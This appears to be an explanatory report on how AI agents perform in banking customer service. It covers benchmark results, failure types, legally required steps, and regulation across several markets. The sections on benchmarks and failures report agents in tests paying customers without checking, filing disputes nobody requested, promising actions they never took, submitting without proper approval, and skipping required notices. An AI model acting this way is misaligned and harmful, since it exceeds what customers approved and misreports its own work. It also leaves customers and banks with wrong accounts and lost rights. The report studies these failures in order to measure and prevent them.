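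The agent first has to verify the customer, who must give two correct details from their date of birth, email, phone number and address. It then has to find the rules for the card, check the transactions and unlock the tool for cancelling. An agent that just freezes the card fails the task, even though the customer is satisfied. Asking the customer to confirm would not prevent this mistake, because the customer asked for the freeze.

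Shi and colleagues also include a longer conversation about a lost wallet, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent freezes two debit cards, finds that the customer also has a credit card, and asks whether that was in the wallet too. The customer says it was, so the agent orders a replacement.

The customer then decides the wallet won't be found and wants both debit cards cancelled and replaced. One of the cards is for a basic account, whose holders must wait 48 hours after cancelling a card before they can order another. The agent therefore cancels both cards but orders only one replacement, which it later activates. A mistake at any of these steps could leave the database wrong.

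### The first results

The table shows how five models scored when they searched the documents with command-line tools and when the researchers gave them the documents they needed.

| Model | Searching, one attempt | Searching, all four attempts | Documents supplied, one attempt | Documents supplied, all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.52% | 9.28% | 32.73% | 18.56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.74% | 9.28% | 39.69% | 26.80% |
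| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.42% | 10.31% | 33.76% | 19.59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.62% | 4.12% | 36.34% | 19.59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.72% | 4.12% | 33.25% | 13.40% |

Every model did better when given the documents, but even Claude Opus 4.5 failed six times in ten. The difficulty therefore lies both in finding the right rule and in applying it correctly.

Models given all 698 documents at once scored only about 12% at best. With no documents, they averaged about 2%, mainly from two tasks that test whether the agent avoids making things up when it has no information.

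The models differed far more in speed than in accuracy. GPT-5.2 typically took about three minutes per reply when it searched with command-line tools, compared with 21 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5. These times depend partly on the suppliers' servers, but three minutes is a long wait for a customer whose cards may have been stolen.

### Passing once and passing every time

Pass^k is the chance that an agent completes the same task correctly in all k separate attempts. A customer cares mostly about pass^1, the chance of success on one attempt. A bank has many customers with the same problem, and pass^4 is the chance that four of them in a row get the right result.

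If every task had the same 25.5% chance of success, the chance of four successes in a row would be 0.255⁴, or about 0.4%, which is less than one of the 97 tasks. GPT-5.2 actually passed nine tasks (9.28%) on all four attempts.

The actual figure is higher because some tasks are much easier for the agent than others. The published scores for one, two, three and four attempts can be used to calculate how many tasks GPT-5.2 passed never, once, twice, three times or four times.

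| Attempts passed out of four | Tasks expected if all were equally hard | Actual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 59 |
| One | 41 | 5 |
| Two | 21 | 14 |
| Three | 5 | 10 |
| Four | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.2 never completed 59 of the tasks, so most of its failures were not due to chance. This is fairly good news for a bank, which could test an agent on each kind of request and send those it always fails to staff. The 14 tasks that it passed twice are more of a problem, because an employee who tried one of them once would have an even chance of seeing it work and concluding that the agent was ready.

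Passing all four attempts doesn't prove that a task is safe to give to an agent either, because an agent that fails one customer in five would still pass all four 41% of the time.

The best pass^4 score without supplied documents was 13.40%, or 13 tasks. It also came from GPT-5.2, but with a search method that looks for documents similar in meaning to the query. That version's single-attempt score was slightly lower, at 24.74%. A bank might still prefer it for its consistency, although a difference of four tasks could easily be chance.

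Even if an agent handles an easy request correctly 98% of the time, its chance of handling it correctly for every customer falls to about 92% with four customers and 36% with 50.

### Why agents fail

Shi and colleagues had LLMs explain the failed attempts and then grouped the explanations. The largest group they describe, about 23% of failures, involved poor searches and unjustified assumptions. In one task, a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus. Many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and never looked at the other accounts.

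Another 14.5% involved products that affect one another. In one case, a customer wanted the highest possible interest on their savings. Some documents advertised a bonus rate for savers who also took out a particular credit card, but a different savings account paid more without any bonus. Many agents recommended the advertised combination.

About 5% of failures came from agents doing things in the wrong order. For example, a customer asks to dispute a transaction and raise their credit limit, but Rho-Bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is open. Agents that handled the requests in the order the customer made them therefore failed.

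In a further 4% of failures, agents trusted the customer too much. One customer claimed that the bank had approved all their disputes and asked for the money, although the agent had just seen that one was still under review. Many agents paid without checking. A dishonest customer could repeat this trick until the bank noticed.

These four groups cover fewer than half of the failures, and LLMs generated the explanations, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

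*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) gave agents files that set out banking procedures and explained how to search. The files helped when the agents also had the right documents, but poor search results sharply lowered every agent's score. An agent that has the procedure for replacing cards can still make mistakes if it has found the rules for the wrong card.

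*𝜏-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, the company that developed the test, describes what stronger agents do differently. They search again when the customer mentions something new, and their searches are more precise. GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, and still scored higher. Stronger agents also stop once they have done what the customer asked, whereas weaker ones sometimes replaced a card correctly and then filed a fraud dispute that the customer had not requested.

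### Scores by December 2026

In the same update, GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. Sierra notes that leading models regularly exceed 80% on its older tests of airline, retail and telecom customer service. In those tests, agents received most of the rules and tools at the start, whereas in τ-Banking they have to search for them.

Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard for the same test, had three models above 50% at the start of December 2026: Qwen3.8 Max (51.3%), Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%). The gap between first and third place is about four attempts out of 485, so their order means very little.

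The rise from 25.5% to 51.3% is also not a clean measure of progress, because the test changed in several ways:

- **The tasks and grading:** in August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a version with updated tasks and a corrected grader. The old grader had made errors when agents ran into trouble and then recovered.
- **The search tools:** Artificial Analysis has agents search for words and patterns of text. Shi and colleagues compared several methods, and Sierra let each model choose among three.
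- **The customer:** GPT-5.4 Mini now plays the customer on the leaderboard, instead of GPT-5.2.
- **The number of attempts:** the leaderboard averages five attempts per task, while the original study used four.

Pinecone, which sells software for searching documents, later gave GPT-5.5's leaderboard score as 46.4%, nine points higher than Sierra's earlier figure. The new grader may explain part of the difference. Pinecone also advertises that an agent using its own software reached 47.4%, the top score at the time, but that lead of one percentage point is only about one task in 97.

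Artificial Analysis runs every τ-Banking task five times but does not give a pass^k score. For a separate test of data analysis, it uses pass^5 as its main result because businesses need the right answer every time, as banks surely do too. If Qwen3.8 Max's score fell by the same proportion as GPT-5.5's between one attempt and four, it would pass about 28% of the tasks on all four attempts.

### Agents that learn from earlier customers

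The agents in these tests start afresh with every customer, so they can't learn from a mistake, such as getting a card replacement wrong, as an employee can. In July 2026, *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested a way to change this. The agent kept written notes, each with a rule for a particular situation, and could search them during later conversations. The underlying model did not change.

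The agent attempted all 97 tasks four times. In one version, it learned after each conversation only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The table shows the average success rate over the four attempts.

| Model | No notes | Told only pass or fail | Also given corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
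| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

These averages understate the improvement, because the agent had no notes at the start. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth.

Pass^4 is a poor measure here because an agent that fails a task once, learns the rule and then passes three times scores the same as one that fails every time. Mistral Large scored 3.1% on pass^4 in all three versions, although it completed 32 tasks at least once with corrections, compared with 13 without notes.

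The agent may simply have memorised the answers, since it saw the same tasks again. In response, Tablan and colleagues point out that the simulated customer's wording varied and that one model's notes helped the other. Mistral Large reached 28.9% when it used notes from Claude Sonnet 5. This suggests that the notes contain useful rules, but the study did not test whether they help with new kinds of request. The three researchers also work for the company that makes the note-keeping software, and they ran each version only once.

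Real feedback would be much less reliable than the test's perfect corrections. More than half of the utility-billing calls that Meyer and colleagues' simulated callers judged successful had failed. If a bank treats a customer's thanks as proof of success, its agent could learn the wrong rule and apply it to later customers. Having staff check new rules before the agent uses them would be safer.

The agent was unreliable even when its notes were correct. After Mistral Large passed a task in the version with corrections, it passed the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time.

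### Interest and loan calculations

Customers also ask questions that require arithmetic, such as how much a loan will cost. *BankMathBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 13,839 problems about deposits, savings and loans, in Korean and English and at three levels of difficulty. The researchers work at KakaoBank, a South Korean digital bank, and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology.

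In one of the hardest questions, a customer borrows 108.5 million won for a year at 3.81% interest and repays the principal in equal monthly installments. After six months the rate rises to 4.11%. How much interest do they pay?

The interest falls every month as the debt shrinks. The customer pays about 1.64 million won in interest in the first six months and 0.65 million in the next six, or 2.29 million in total. A model that calculated interest on the full loan for the whole year would get about 4.30 million won, nearly twice the correct answer. Because of that error, the customer might turn down a loan they could afford.

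The best general-purpose model got 71.2% of the basic English questions right. The best score was 14.4% on questions comparing two products and 10.3% on those with several conditions, like the loan question above. The models date from 2024 and mid-2025, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best models could do in late 2026.

The more lasting result is how much a calculator helped. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on similar questions. It still answered only 1.8% of the hardest English questions exactly right, although its typical error was under 2%. When the model wrote the formula and a calculator did the sums, its score rose to 74.0%. The training had taught it to set up the problem, but it kept making small arithmetic mistakes.

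A small error can matter if the bank's reply is a quote. An assistant should therefore pass the loan's terms to the bank's own calculator, which also rounds figures the way the bank does. The model can still choose the wrong repayment method or leave out a fee, so the reply should show the terms used in the calculation.

### From an invented bank to a real one

The tasks in τ-Banking are deliberately hard and most real requests are much simpler, so a score of 51.3% does not mean that a bank's assistant would fail half its customers. Customers often ask Erica for an account number or a past transaction, and Ryt AI's payment agent has only five fields to fill in. An agent that can't reorganise four accounts in the right order may still do these simpler tasks well.

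A real bank could be harder in other ways. LLMs wrote most of Rho-Bank's documents from one consistent set of facts, whereas a real bank may have contradictory documents or an outdated fee table. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers don't reproduce the ambiguous, ungrammatical or regional language that real people use. Someone who mixes Hindi and English, as many UPI customers do, might get worse results.

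The test also has no human score for comparison. The reviewers showed that people could solve each task when given the right documents, but an employee who had to search 698 documents while a customer waited might often fail too. Rho-Bank's rules would be as new to that employee as they are to the agent. Giving the same tasks to call-centre staff would show how much of the agents' failure rate is due to the difficulty of the tasks.

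The scoring also treats all failures equally. In one task, the agent must waive a customer's annual card fee until a particular date. Recording the wrong date counts the same as closing the wrong account, even though the second mistake could leave a customer unable to pay rent. And a correct database may not show that the agent skipped a step, such as giving a warning that the law requires.

A bank would learn more by running this kind of test on its own documents and its customers' most common requests. It could repeat each request many times, separate serious failures from trivial ones, and let the agent change accounts only for requests it handles reliably.

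## A test of whether AI agents follow the steps the law requires

τ-Banking can miss a skipped step that leaves no trace in the bank's database. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBENCH*, looked for exactly these omissions. Their benchmark, CXBench, has 120 customer-service tasks, 20 each in banking, insurance, telecommunications, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Each run gets one grade for its result and another for the steps taken on the way. A run that reaches the right result but fails on the steps is a false-pass. In banking, agents reached the right result in 94% of runs, but only 6% of runs also passed on the steps.

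### Two identical disputes

When a customer reports a payment they didn't authorise, two AI agents could file the same dispute even though only one tells the customer to confirm the report in writing and gives the address. A test that checks only the filed dispute would pass both agents.

A customer who doesn't hear about the letter and is disputing a $600 shop payment could be without the money for three months. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, part of Regulation E, a bank that receives an oral report may require written confirmation within ten business days. It must tell the customer this, and give the address, when the customer makes the report. If the letter doesn't arrive in time, the bank must still investigate, but it no longer has to credit the account in the meantime. The investigation can take 45 days, or 90 for a debit card payment in a shop.

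Under the CFPB's official interpretation, the bank also doesn't owe the temporary credit if the letter arrives late because the customer sent it to the wrong address. An agent that never mentioned the letter would have put the bank in breach, but the customer would need to know the rule to complain about it.

This duty covers oral reports, so it applies more clearly to a voice assistant than to a chatbot. Section 1005.11 doesn't specify whether a typed chat counts as oral or written.

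### Turning a legal duty into a check

Yu and colleagues extracted 55 duties from regulatory texts and merged duplicates to get 53. For each one they wrote a rule card, which links the duty to the evidence that should appear in the record of the conversation. The card for the notice about written confirmation works like this:

| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Legal source | Regulation E's rule on written confirmation |
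| When it applies | The customer reports the error orally, and the bank requires written confirmation |
| What the agent must do | Tell the customer about the requirement and give the address |
| Evidence | The record shows that the agent gave the customer this information |
| Check | The agent did so before asking the customer to confirm the draft dispute |

The researchers set the deadline in the last row themselves. The regulation requires the notice when the customer reports the error, so the test has to tie that moment to a specific point in the record. An agent that gives the notice one message after the deadline fails, even if the customer is still on the line and has lost nothing.

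Ordinary software checks anything with a definite answer: whether events happened in the right order, whether the agent used a forbidden tool, and whether the submitted dispute matches what the customer confirmed. An LLM, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, judges the agent's wording against a checklist for the task, for example by looking for promises about the outcome that the agent had no basis to make. The agent doesn't have to use any exact phrase.

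To pass on the steps, a run must pass every fixed check and every item the LLM judges, however minor, so even a fairly careful agent is likely to score low. If an agent met each of 15 requirements 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 15 in only 21% of runs. A low pass rate therefore doesn't mean that agents ignore most of their duties. Yu and colleagues don't report how many runs failed only on minor points.

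### How often agents passed

Each of seven models attempted every task once, for 840 runs in total. They reached the right result in 582 runs (69.3%), but only 116 runs (13.8%) also followed the required steps. The other 466 runs, 80.1% of those with the right result, were false-passes because they failed on the steps.

The gap was widest in banking. Agents reached the right result in 132 of 140 banking runs, the highest rate in any of the six fields, but only eight runs passed both checks. A bank that checked only whether the agent had filed the right dispute would have counted 124 faulty runs as successes. CXBench's banking tasks are evidently much easier to finish than those in τ-Banking, where the best agents complete only about half. This makes CXBench's tasks closer to customers' everyday requests, and the results suggest that agents can omit required steps even when a request is easy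 to complete.

Grading the steps also changed the order of the models.

| Model | Right result | Right result and required steps |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash ties for first place when only results count, but falls to fifth when the steps count too, while GPT-5.4 rises from fifth to second. GLM-5.1 leads GPT-5.4 by a single run. Only six of the 21 pairwise comparisons between models were statistically significant, so most of the differences could be due to chance.

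None of these was among the strongest models by late 2026. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on customer-service cases with company policies to follow. Google's Gemini 3.8 scored 94.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 82.7 and MiniMax M3 only 22.7. Newer models may well do better on CXBench too, but *PersonaChatBench* graded whether agents completed the task within company policy, not whether they gave each notice the law requires.

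### What agents leave out

Agents broke 35 of the 53 fixed rules at least once. In insurance, they repeatedly failed to read a summary of the policy before checking whether the person reporting a claim had the authority to do so. They broke this rule in 47 of the 88 false-passes in insurance. However, the rule comes from insurers' working procedures, and the regulations the researchers cite don't explicitly require that order. Dropping the rule would have raised Qwen3.6 Plus from 18 passes to 24, the largest gain the researchers found from removing a single rule, but no model would have overtaken one that had scored higher.

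In one insurance run, GPT-5.4 mini prepared a request to review a claim as a total loss and gave the required notices. It then corrected the draft, the customer confirmed the new version, and the software submitted it. The result was right, but the agent never checked the customer's authority or made clear that the notices also applied to the corrected request. The same could easily happen in banking if a customer changed a disputed amount from $60 to $600 halfway through.

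The LLM judge alone rejected 329 of the 466 false-passes, the fixed checks alone rejected 38, and both rejected the other 99. The main result therefore depends heavily on how accurately the judge evaluates conversations.

One software engineer checked the judge's verdicts on 120 of GPT-5.4 mini's runs. The engineer agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 fails, but would have failed ten of the 33 runs it passed. The judge was therefore too lenient more often than too harsh, which is reassuring given how strict the scoring is. But the team had used these runs to refine the judge, so its accuracy on new ones is probably lower. Replacing the judge with GPT-6 Astra barely changed the overall pass rate on 720 runs, from 13.9% to 14.7%, though both judges are OpenAI models and could make the same mistakes.

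In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found the same problem in shopping and airline tasks. They re-graded three models on an older benchmark related to τ-Banking and found violations in 27–78% of the runs that had counted as successes. They also read all 131 suspect airline runs themselves and confirmed violations in about 94% or more of them for each model. One of GPT-5's recurring failures was to say it would do something, get the customer's agreement and then never make the tool call. When the grading included the required steps, its pass^4 score on the shopping tasks fell from 58% to 24%.

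### When software controls the submission

In CXBench's normal set-up, an agent can't file a dispute itself. It drafts the dispute and asks the customer to confirm the details, and the software submits the draft if it matches what the customer confirmed. This is level 3 authority, with the confirmation step built into the system instead of left to the model.

Yu and colleagues compared this with a version in which GPT-5.4 could submit actions itself. The share of runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%, mostly because the scoring still penalised the agent for submitting anything itself, although it now had permission. When the researchers removed all the checks related to submission, 18.3% of these runs passed. The remaining difference of 2.5 percentage points could easily be chance, so the fall is not strong evidence for software control.

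That correction may overcorrect. When the researchers removed only the ban on submitting, nine of the 120 direct runs passed. Another 13 passed only after the researchers also dropped other checks, including whether the customer had confirmed the action and whether the submitted details matched. In some of those runs, GPT-5.4 may have acted without proper approval, which the software is meant to prevent.

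The description of this experiment is also confusing. The paper says that both versions use the same recorded conversations and that neither the agent nor the simulated customer was run again. But the share of correct results differs between the versions, at 64.2% and 67.5%, so there were probably two sets of conversations.

Controlling the submission protects customers from actions they didn't approve, but it doesn't ensure that the agent explains their rights. A bank could use the same method to do that. When a customer reports an error by phone, the software could play a fixed message about written confirmation, including the address, before it accepts the customer's approval of the draft, so the explanation wouldn't depend on the model. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), who work for the customer-service software company Observe.AI, also concluded from their own benchmark in *Beyond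 IVR* that structured control of the workflow is important.

Dividing the work among several agents can also cause omissions. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) simulated identity and money-laundering checks at a retail bank and graded the results using only fixed rules. In one task, a customer has the same name as a politician, but a different date of birth and nationality show that they are someone else. If the agent that discovers this leaves it out of its summary, the agent that makes the decision may wrongly treat the customer as a risk. In the hardest tasks, a small open model lost such facts in 22 of 26 cases when a central agent delegated the work to others. GPT-4.1 mini lost them in only one of 18, and a single agent doing everything lost none. Both models are old and failed nearly all the tasks, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But Commonwealth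 Bank's assistant also has a central agent that passes customers on, and the bank would do well to check whether facts are lost when it does.

### Engineers' rules and no human comparison

The people who turned the law into checks were mostly software engineers. Three senior engineers reviewed each rule and settled disagreements by discussion and voting. Staff from industry also reviewed the rules, but there was no independent legal review. Yu and colleagues say a false-pass is not a finding that anyone broke the law. Genesys, which sells customer-service software, paid for part of the research and employs one of the researchers.

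Yu and colleagues also didn't test human staff. The pass rate in banking was 6%, but employees might also do badly if a single missed item failed the whole conversation. Sonbuchner writes that Federal Reserve examiners found banks whose letters to customers didn't match what the bank did when it took back a temporary credit. Other banks corrected an error but forgot to refund the lost interest or the overdraft fee it had caused. Sonbuchner gives no rates, so these cases show only that people make such mistakes too. As with τ-Banking, a fair comparison would need call-centre staff to do the same tasks.

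### Whether every customer gets the same treatment

An agent can give every required notice and still treat customers unfairly. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* tested how seven models handled complaints about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and ride-hailing or delivery companies. It didn't cover banks, but banks' assistants also have to deal with angry customers.

Agents often offered money before they had most of the relevant facts. They could give up to $200 as a gesture of goodwill. Qwen3-32B made an offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when it had about a fifth of the facts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually waited a little longer, but had only about a quarter of the facts on average when it first offered money. At a bank, an early offer of $30 could persuade a customer to drop a complaint about a fee that the bank had charged wrongly for two years.

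The customer's manner also affected how agents handled complaints. Agents often failed to ask passive customers the questions needed to move the complaint forward, and very aggressive customers could push them into giving too much. In one conversation about a $399 airport lounge membership, Qwen3-32B raised its offer from $50 to $200 and then $300 as the customer kept objecting, then lowered it to $200.

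Written procedures helped all four models that received them. GPT-5's average score for fair handling rose from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5. Adding examples of past cases to the procedures cancelled most of that gain, perhaps because the two were hard for the model to reconcile. The study has no scores for human staff.

Deng and colleagues offer a good way to test for unequal treatment. They keep the task the same, change only the simulated customer, and include a neutral customer for comparison, which Kindlee's test of vulnerable customers lacked. CXBench already has a suitable task, in which a cash machine pays out $60 but the bank takes $100 from the account. A bank could run this task many times with a calm customer, an angry one and one who barely answers, and count how often each is told they need to send a letter.

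## What supervisors require, and who is liable for a wrong answer

The duties that CXBench checks, such as telling a customer to confirm a dispute in writing, apply whether a person or a machine answers. By December 2026 the European Union and South Korea also had binding laws that make companies tell people when they are dealing with AI. Elsewhere, banks mostly had to follow general banking and consumer law, along with guidance on AI that created no new duties. Who pays when an assistant sends money to the wrong person still depends largely on payment law that predates these assistants.

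### How much force each text has

| Market | Main text | Force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Framework for bank examiners (November 2026) | Guidance for examiners, not banks |
| United Kingdom | Consumer Duty and Senior Managers Regime | Binding, but not written for AI |
| European Union | AI Act, Article 50 | Binding since 2 August 2026 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Binding since 22 January 2026 |
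| Hong Kong | Circular on generative AI (August 2024) | Guidance |
| Singapore | Draft guidelines on AI risk (November 2025) | Proposal |
| India | Report of a central bank committee (August 2025) | Recommendations |
| Malaysia | Technology-risk policy | Binding, but not written for AI |
| Malaysia | Discussion paper on AI (August 2025) | Discussion only |
| Brazil | Consumer code and rules for Pix | Binding, but not written for AI |
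| South Africa | Joint study by two regulators (November 2025) | Study, with no new duties |

The United States has some of the most detailed supervisory material but some of the weakest obligations. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing the 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank acts on a faulty model. The new guidance, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast. It also excludes software that simply follows fixed rules. It therefore does not cover rule-based chatbots or LLM agents, but it may cover a statistical intent classifier like Erica's. Even where the guidance applies, supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it.

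The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that LLMs are still subject to the general risk-management expectations that apply to every bank. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that federal examiners were already asking about AI governance, suppliers and "kill switches" in routine examinations. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own set of questions and risk tiers in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

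The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent presidential order. Its scope includes customer service and payments. Banks don't have to use the framework, even to assess themselves (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026), but they will probably read it closely because it shows them what an examiner may ask.

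### Telling customers that they are talking to a machine

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a company that provides an AI system meant to talk to people must make sure they know it is AI, unless that is obvious. Houthoff's *AI Act*, a law firm's guide, gives customer-service chatbots as an example and explains that the duty applies whether or not the law classes the system as high-risk. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, although lawmakers postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027. For systems already on the market, a related duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it applies from 2 December 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *One Month to Go* (2026).

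Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). A bank with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. South Korea's AI Basic Act also requires companies to tell users in advance that they are using generative AI, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

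The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) addresses disclosure through guidance. Its circular *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out principles for customer-facing systems. According to Fintech News Hong Kong's summary, banks should tell customers that they use generative AI, what it is for and what its limits are. Explaining the limits takes more than an "AI assistant" label, because a customer who knows only that the chatbot is a machine may send it a fraud report it can't take and wait for a reply instead of ringing the bank.

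The Consumer Duty, the UK's main rule on how financial companies treat retail customers, requires companies to give customers information they can understand and to help them avoid foreseeable harm. A bank that let customers believe they were writing to a person would struggle to defend that, but the FCA would have to argue from these general requirements because the Duty has no separate requirement to label a chatbot. The Reserve Bank of India's committee also recommended openness about AI, but this would become binding only if the Reserve Bank made it a rule.

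Telling customers that AI wrote an answer helps most if they act on that information. In a Hong Kong survey by HSBC (2025), 49% of respondents doubted the accuracy of services that use AI. They might check an answer about a loan if they knew AI had written it. But a label does not help customers who have no other way to get an answer, and it does not make the answer more accurate.

### Reaching a person

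The EU also has a rule on this, though not in the AI Act. Directive 2023/2673, on financial services sold at a distance, gives customers who use an online tool such as a chatbot a right to human help before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Member states had to apply it from 19 June 2026. The right is strongest before the contract is signed, so it helps someone choosing a loan more than someone who has lost a card.

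Brazil has an older and broader rule. A 2022 decree on customer-service lines requires companies in federally regulated sectors, such as banking, to have people answer the phone for at least eight hours a day. Customers whose problems ia.i or BIA can't solve should therefore be able to phone a person, though perhaps not at night.

The Hong Kong circular asks banks to let customers opt out of decisions by generative AI or ask for a human where necessary. If a bank can't offer an opt-out, it should give customers a way to have the decision reviewed. Under the UK's Consumer Duty, banks must not put unreasonable barriers in the way of customers who need support. The "doom loop" that the CFPB described in the United States would probably count as such a barrier. However, no rule sets a waiting time like California's 15 minutes.

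Many texts also call for human oversight, which is different from a right to speak to a person. In the OCC's framework, a "human in the loop" reviews an action before it happens, while a "human on the loop" watches the system and can intervene. Both are usually employees. A bank could have staff watching its assistant and still give the customer with the missing £60 no way to contact them.

South Africa's data protection law gives people some protection against important decisions based solely on automated profiling, such as the refusal of a loan. An assistant's wrong answer about a fee would not normally count as such a decision.

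### Testing, monitoring and who answers for mistakes

The most useful idea in the OCC's framework is that a bank's controls could increase with the consequences of a mistake, not with how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts text for staff (OCC, 2026). By the same reasoning, level 2 authority needs fewer safeguards than level 3 or 4, even if the same LLM operates at all three levels.

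Before launch, a bank may document an assistant's purpose, which data and systems it can reach, what it is allowed to do and when a person has to review its work. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A satisfaction score would be enough for an examiner interested in average performance, but to find a payment error that happens once in 100,000 attempts, the bank would have to search its records for that specific error. The OCC framework uses "may" throughout, so an examiner can ask about all of this but can't treat the document as a list of requirements.

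Singapore's central bank proposed something similar in its draft guidelines. Financial institutions would list every use of AI, rank each by its potential impact, and test and monitor it throughout its life. Boards and senior managers would oversee the process. The draft builds on voluntary principles from 2018 on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, under which institutions should already take the same responsibility for decisions by AI as for those by people.

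A Reserve Bank of India committee made 26 recommendations in August 2025 in its framework for responsible and ethical enablement of AI (*FREE-AI*). They include a board-approved AI policy at each institution, an inventory of AI systems, audits, simulated attacks and reporting of AI incidents. Incident reports would be particularly useful. If five banks each saw two cases of an assistant confusing *saat* (seven) with *saath* (sixty), each bank might dismiss its own two, but the Reserve Bank would have reports of all ten.

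In the UK, a bank must make named senior managers responsible for its main activities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can take action against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The manager remains responsible even if the bank buys the model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Under the Hong Kong circular, which Shen describes in the South China Morning Post as non-binding, boards and senior management should "remain accountable for all the GenAI-driven decisions and processes".

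The AI Act's disclosure duty, by contrast, falls on the system's provider. A bank that builds its own chatbot is the provider, but if it buys a finished one, the supplier may be. The bank and the supplier need to agree who adds the notice, or each could assume the other has done it.

At the FCA's request, Mills (2026) examined in *The Mills Review* whether the regulator's approach will hold up as assistants begin to act for customers. The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime will stay as they are, although in *Report issued by the Mills Review* A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI and to publish examples of good and poor practice. According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, the review found that the framework is broadly sound but may come under strain as AI gains autonomy. With a level 4 assistant, for example, a manager can point to tests and limits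 to show that they took reasonable steps, but it is less clear how many wrong payments a year are compatible with having taken them.

### What ten Hong Kong banks learned in a supervised trial

Since 2024 the HKMA has run a "sandbox", a controlled setting where banks develop and test generative AI with feedback from supervisors. Its *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) describes the first round, in which ten banks tested 15 uses chosen from more than 40 proposals. These uses included chatbots, fraud detection and reports on suspicious transactions. The trials ran in 2025 and produced an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

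One bank built a chatbot to answer customers' questions in English, Traditional Chinese and Simplified Chinese. The work went as follows:

1. **Collecting answers.** Staff copied product details and common questions from the bank's public website by hand, to avoid picking up errors or irrelevant text, and wrote question-and-answer pairs in English.
2. **A small trial.** The bank trained a model with about three billion parameters and found that it answered noticeably better in some languages than in others.
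3. **Balancing the languages.** The bank made the English pairs the single authoritative version and produced both Chinese versions from them, so each language had the same material.
4. **New questions.** The retrained model then faced questions it had not seen. It did badly on subjects that the training data barely covered, so the bank added more pairs on them.
5. **Variety.** Staff split complicated questions into simple ones. Another LLM suggested different ways to ask each, and experts checked them.

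A single average score could easily have hidden the language problem. Translation did not fully solve it, because banking terms differ between Traditional and Simplified Chinese, and the machine translations needed specific instructions and checks.

Several banks that hoped to stop hallucination with careful written instructions generally found that they also needed retrieval, further training or both. The instructions helped, but small changes in wording could alter the output. In a trial unrelated to customer service, a bank asked a model to write reports on suspected money laundering. With better instructions and examples, the drafts scored below 0.02 on two measures of how closely they matched experts' reports, where 1 is a perfect match. Once the model had been trained on 1,000 examples, its drafts scored above 0.86. Both measures compare wording, so a report could score well and still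 name the wrong account.

Further training also caused problems. One bank found that a model trained on too few examples of fraud alerts invented details when it extracted data, so the bank added more varied examples. Another found that product and service names in the training data confused its model. It taught the model to write placeholders instead of the names, and ordinary software then filled in the current details from a database. A chatbot that writes "the annual fee is [FEE]" doesn't rely on its training data for the amount, though it can still choose the wrong card.

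The most original part of the trial was a test for unequal treatment. The bank wrote pairs of questions that were identical except for one fact about the customer, such as age or nationality. It then hid that fact in the answers and compared their content, clarity and tone across more than 500 results.

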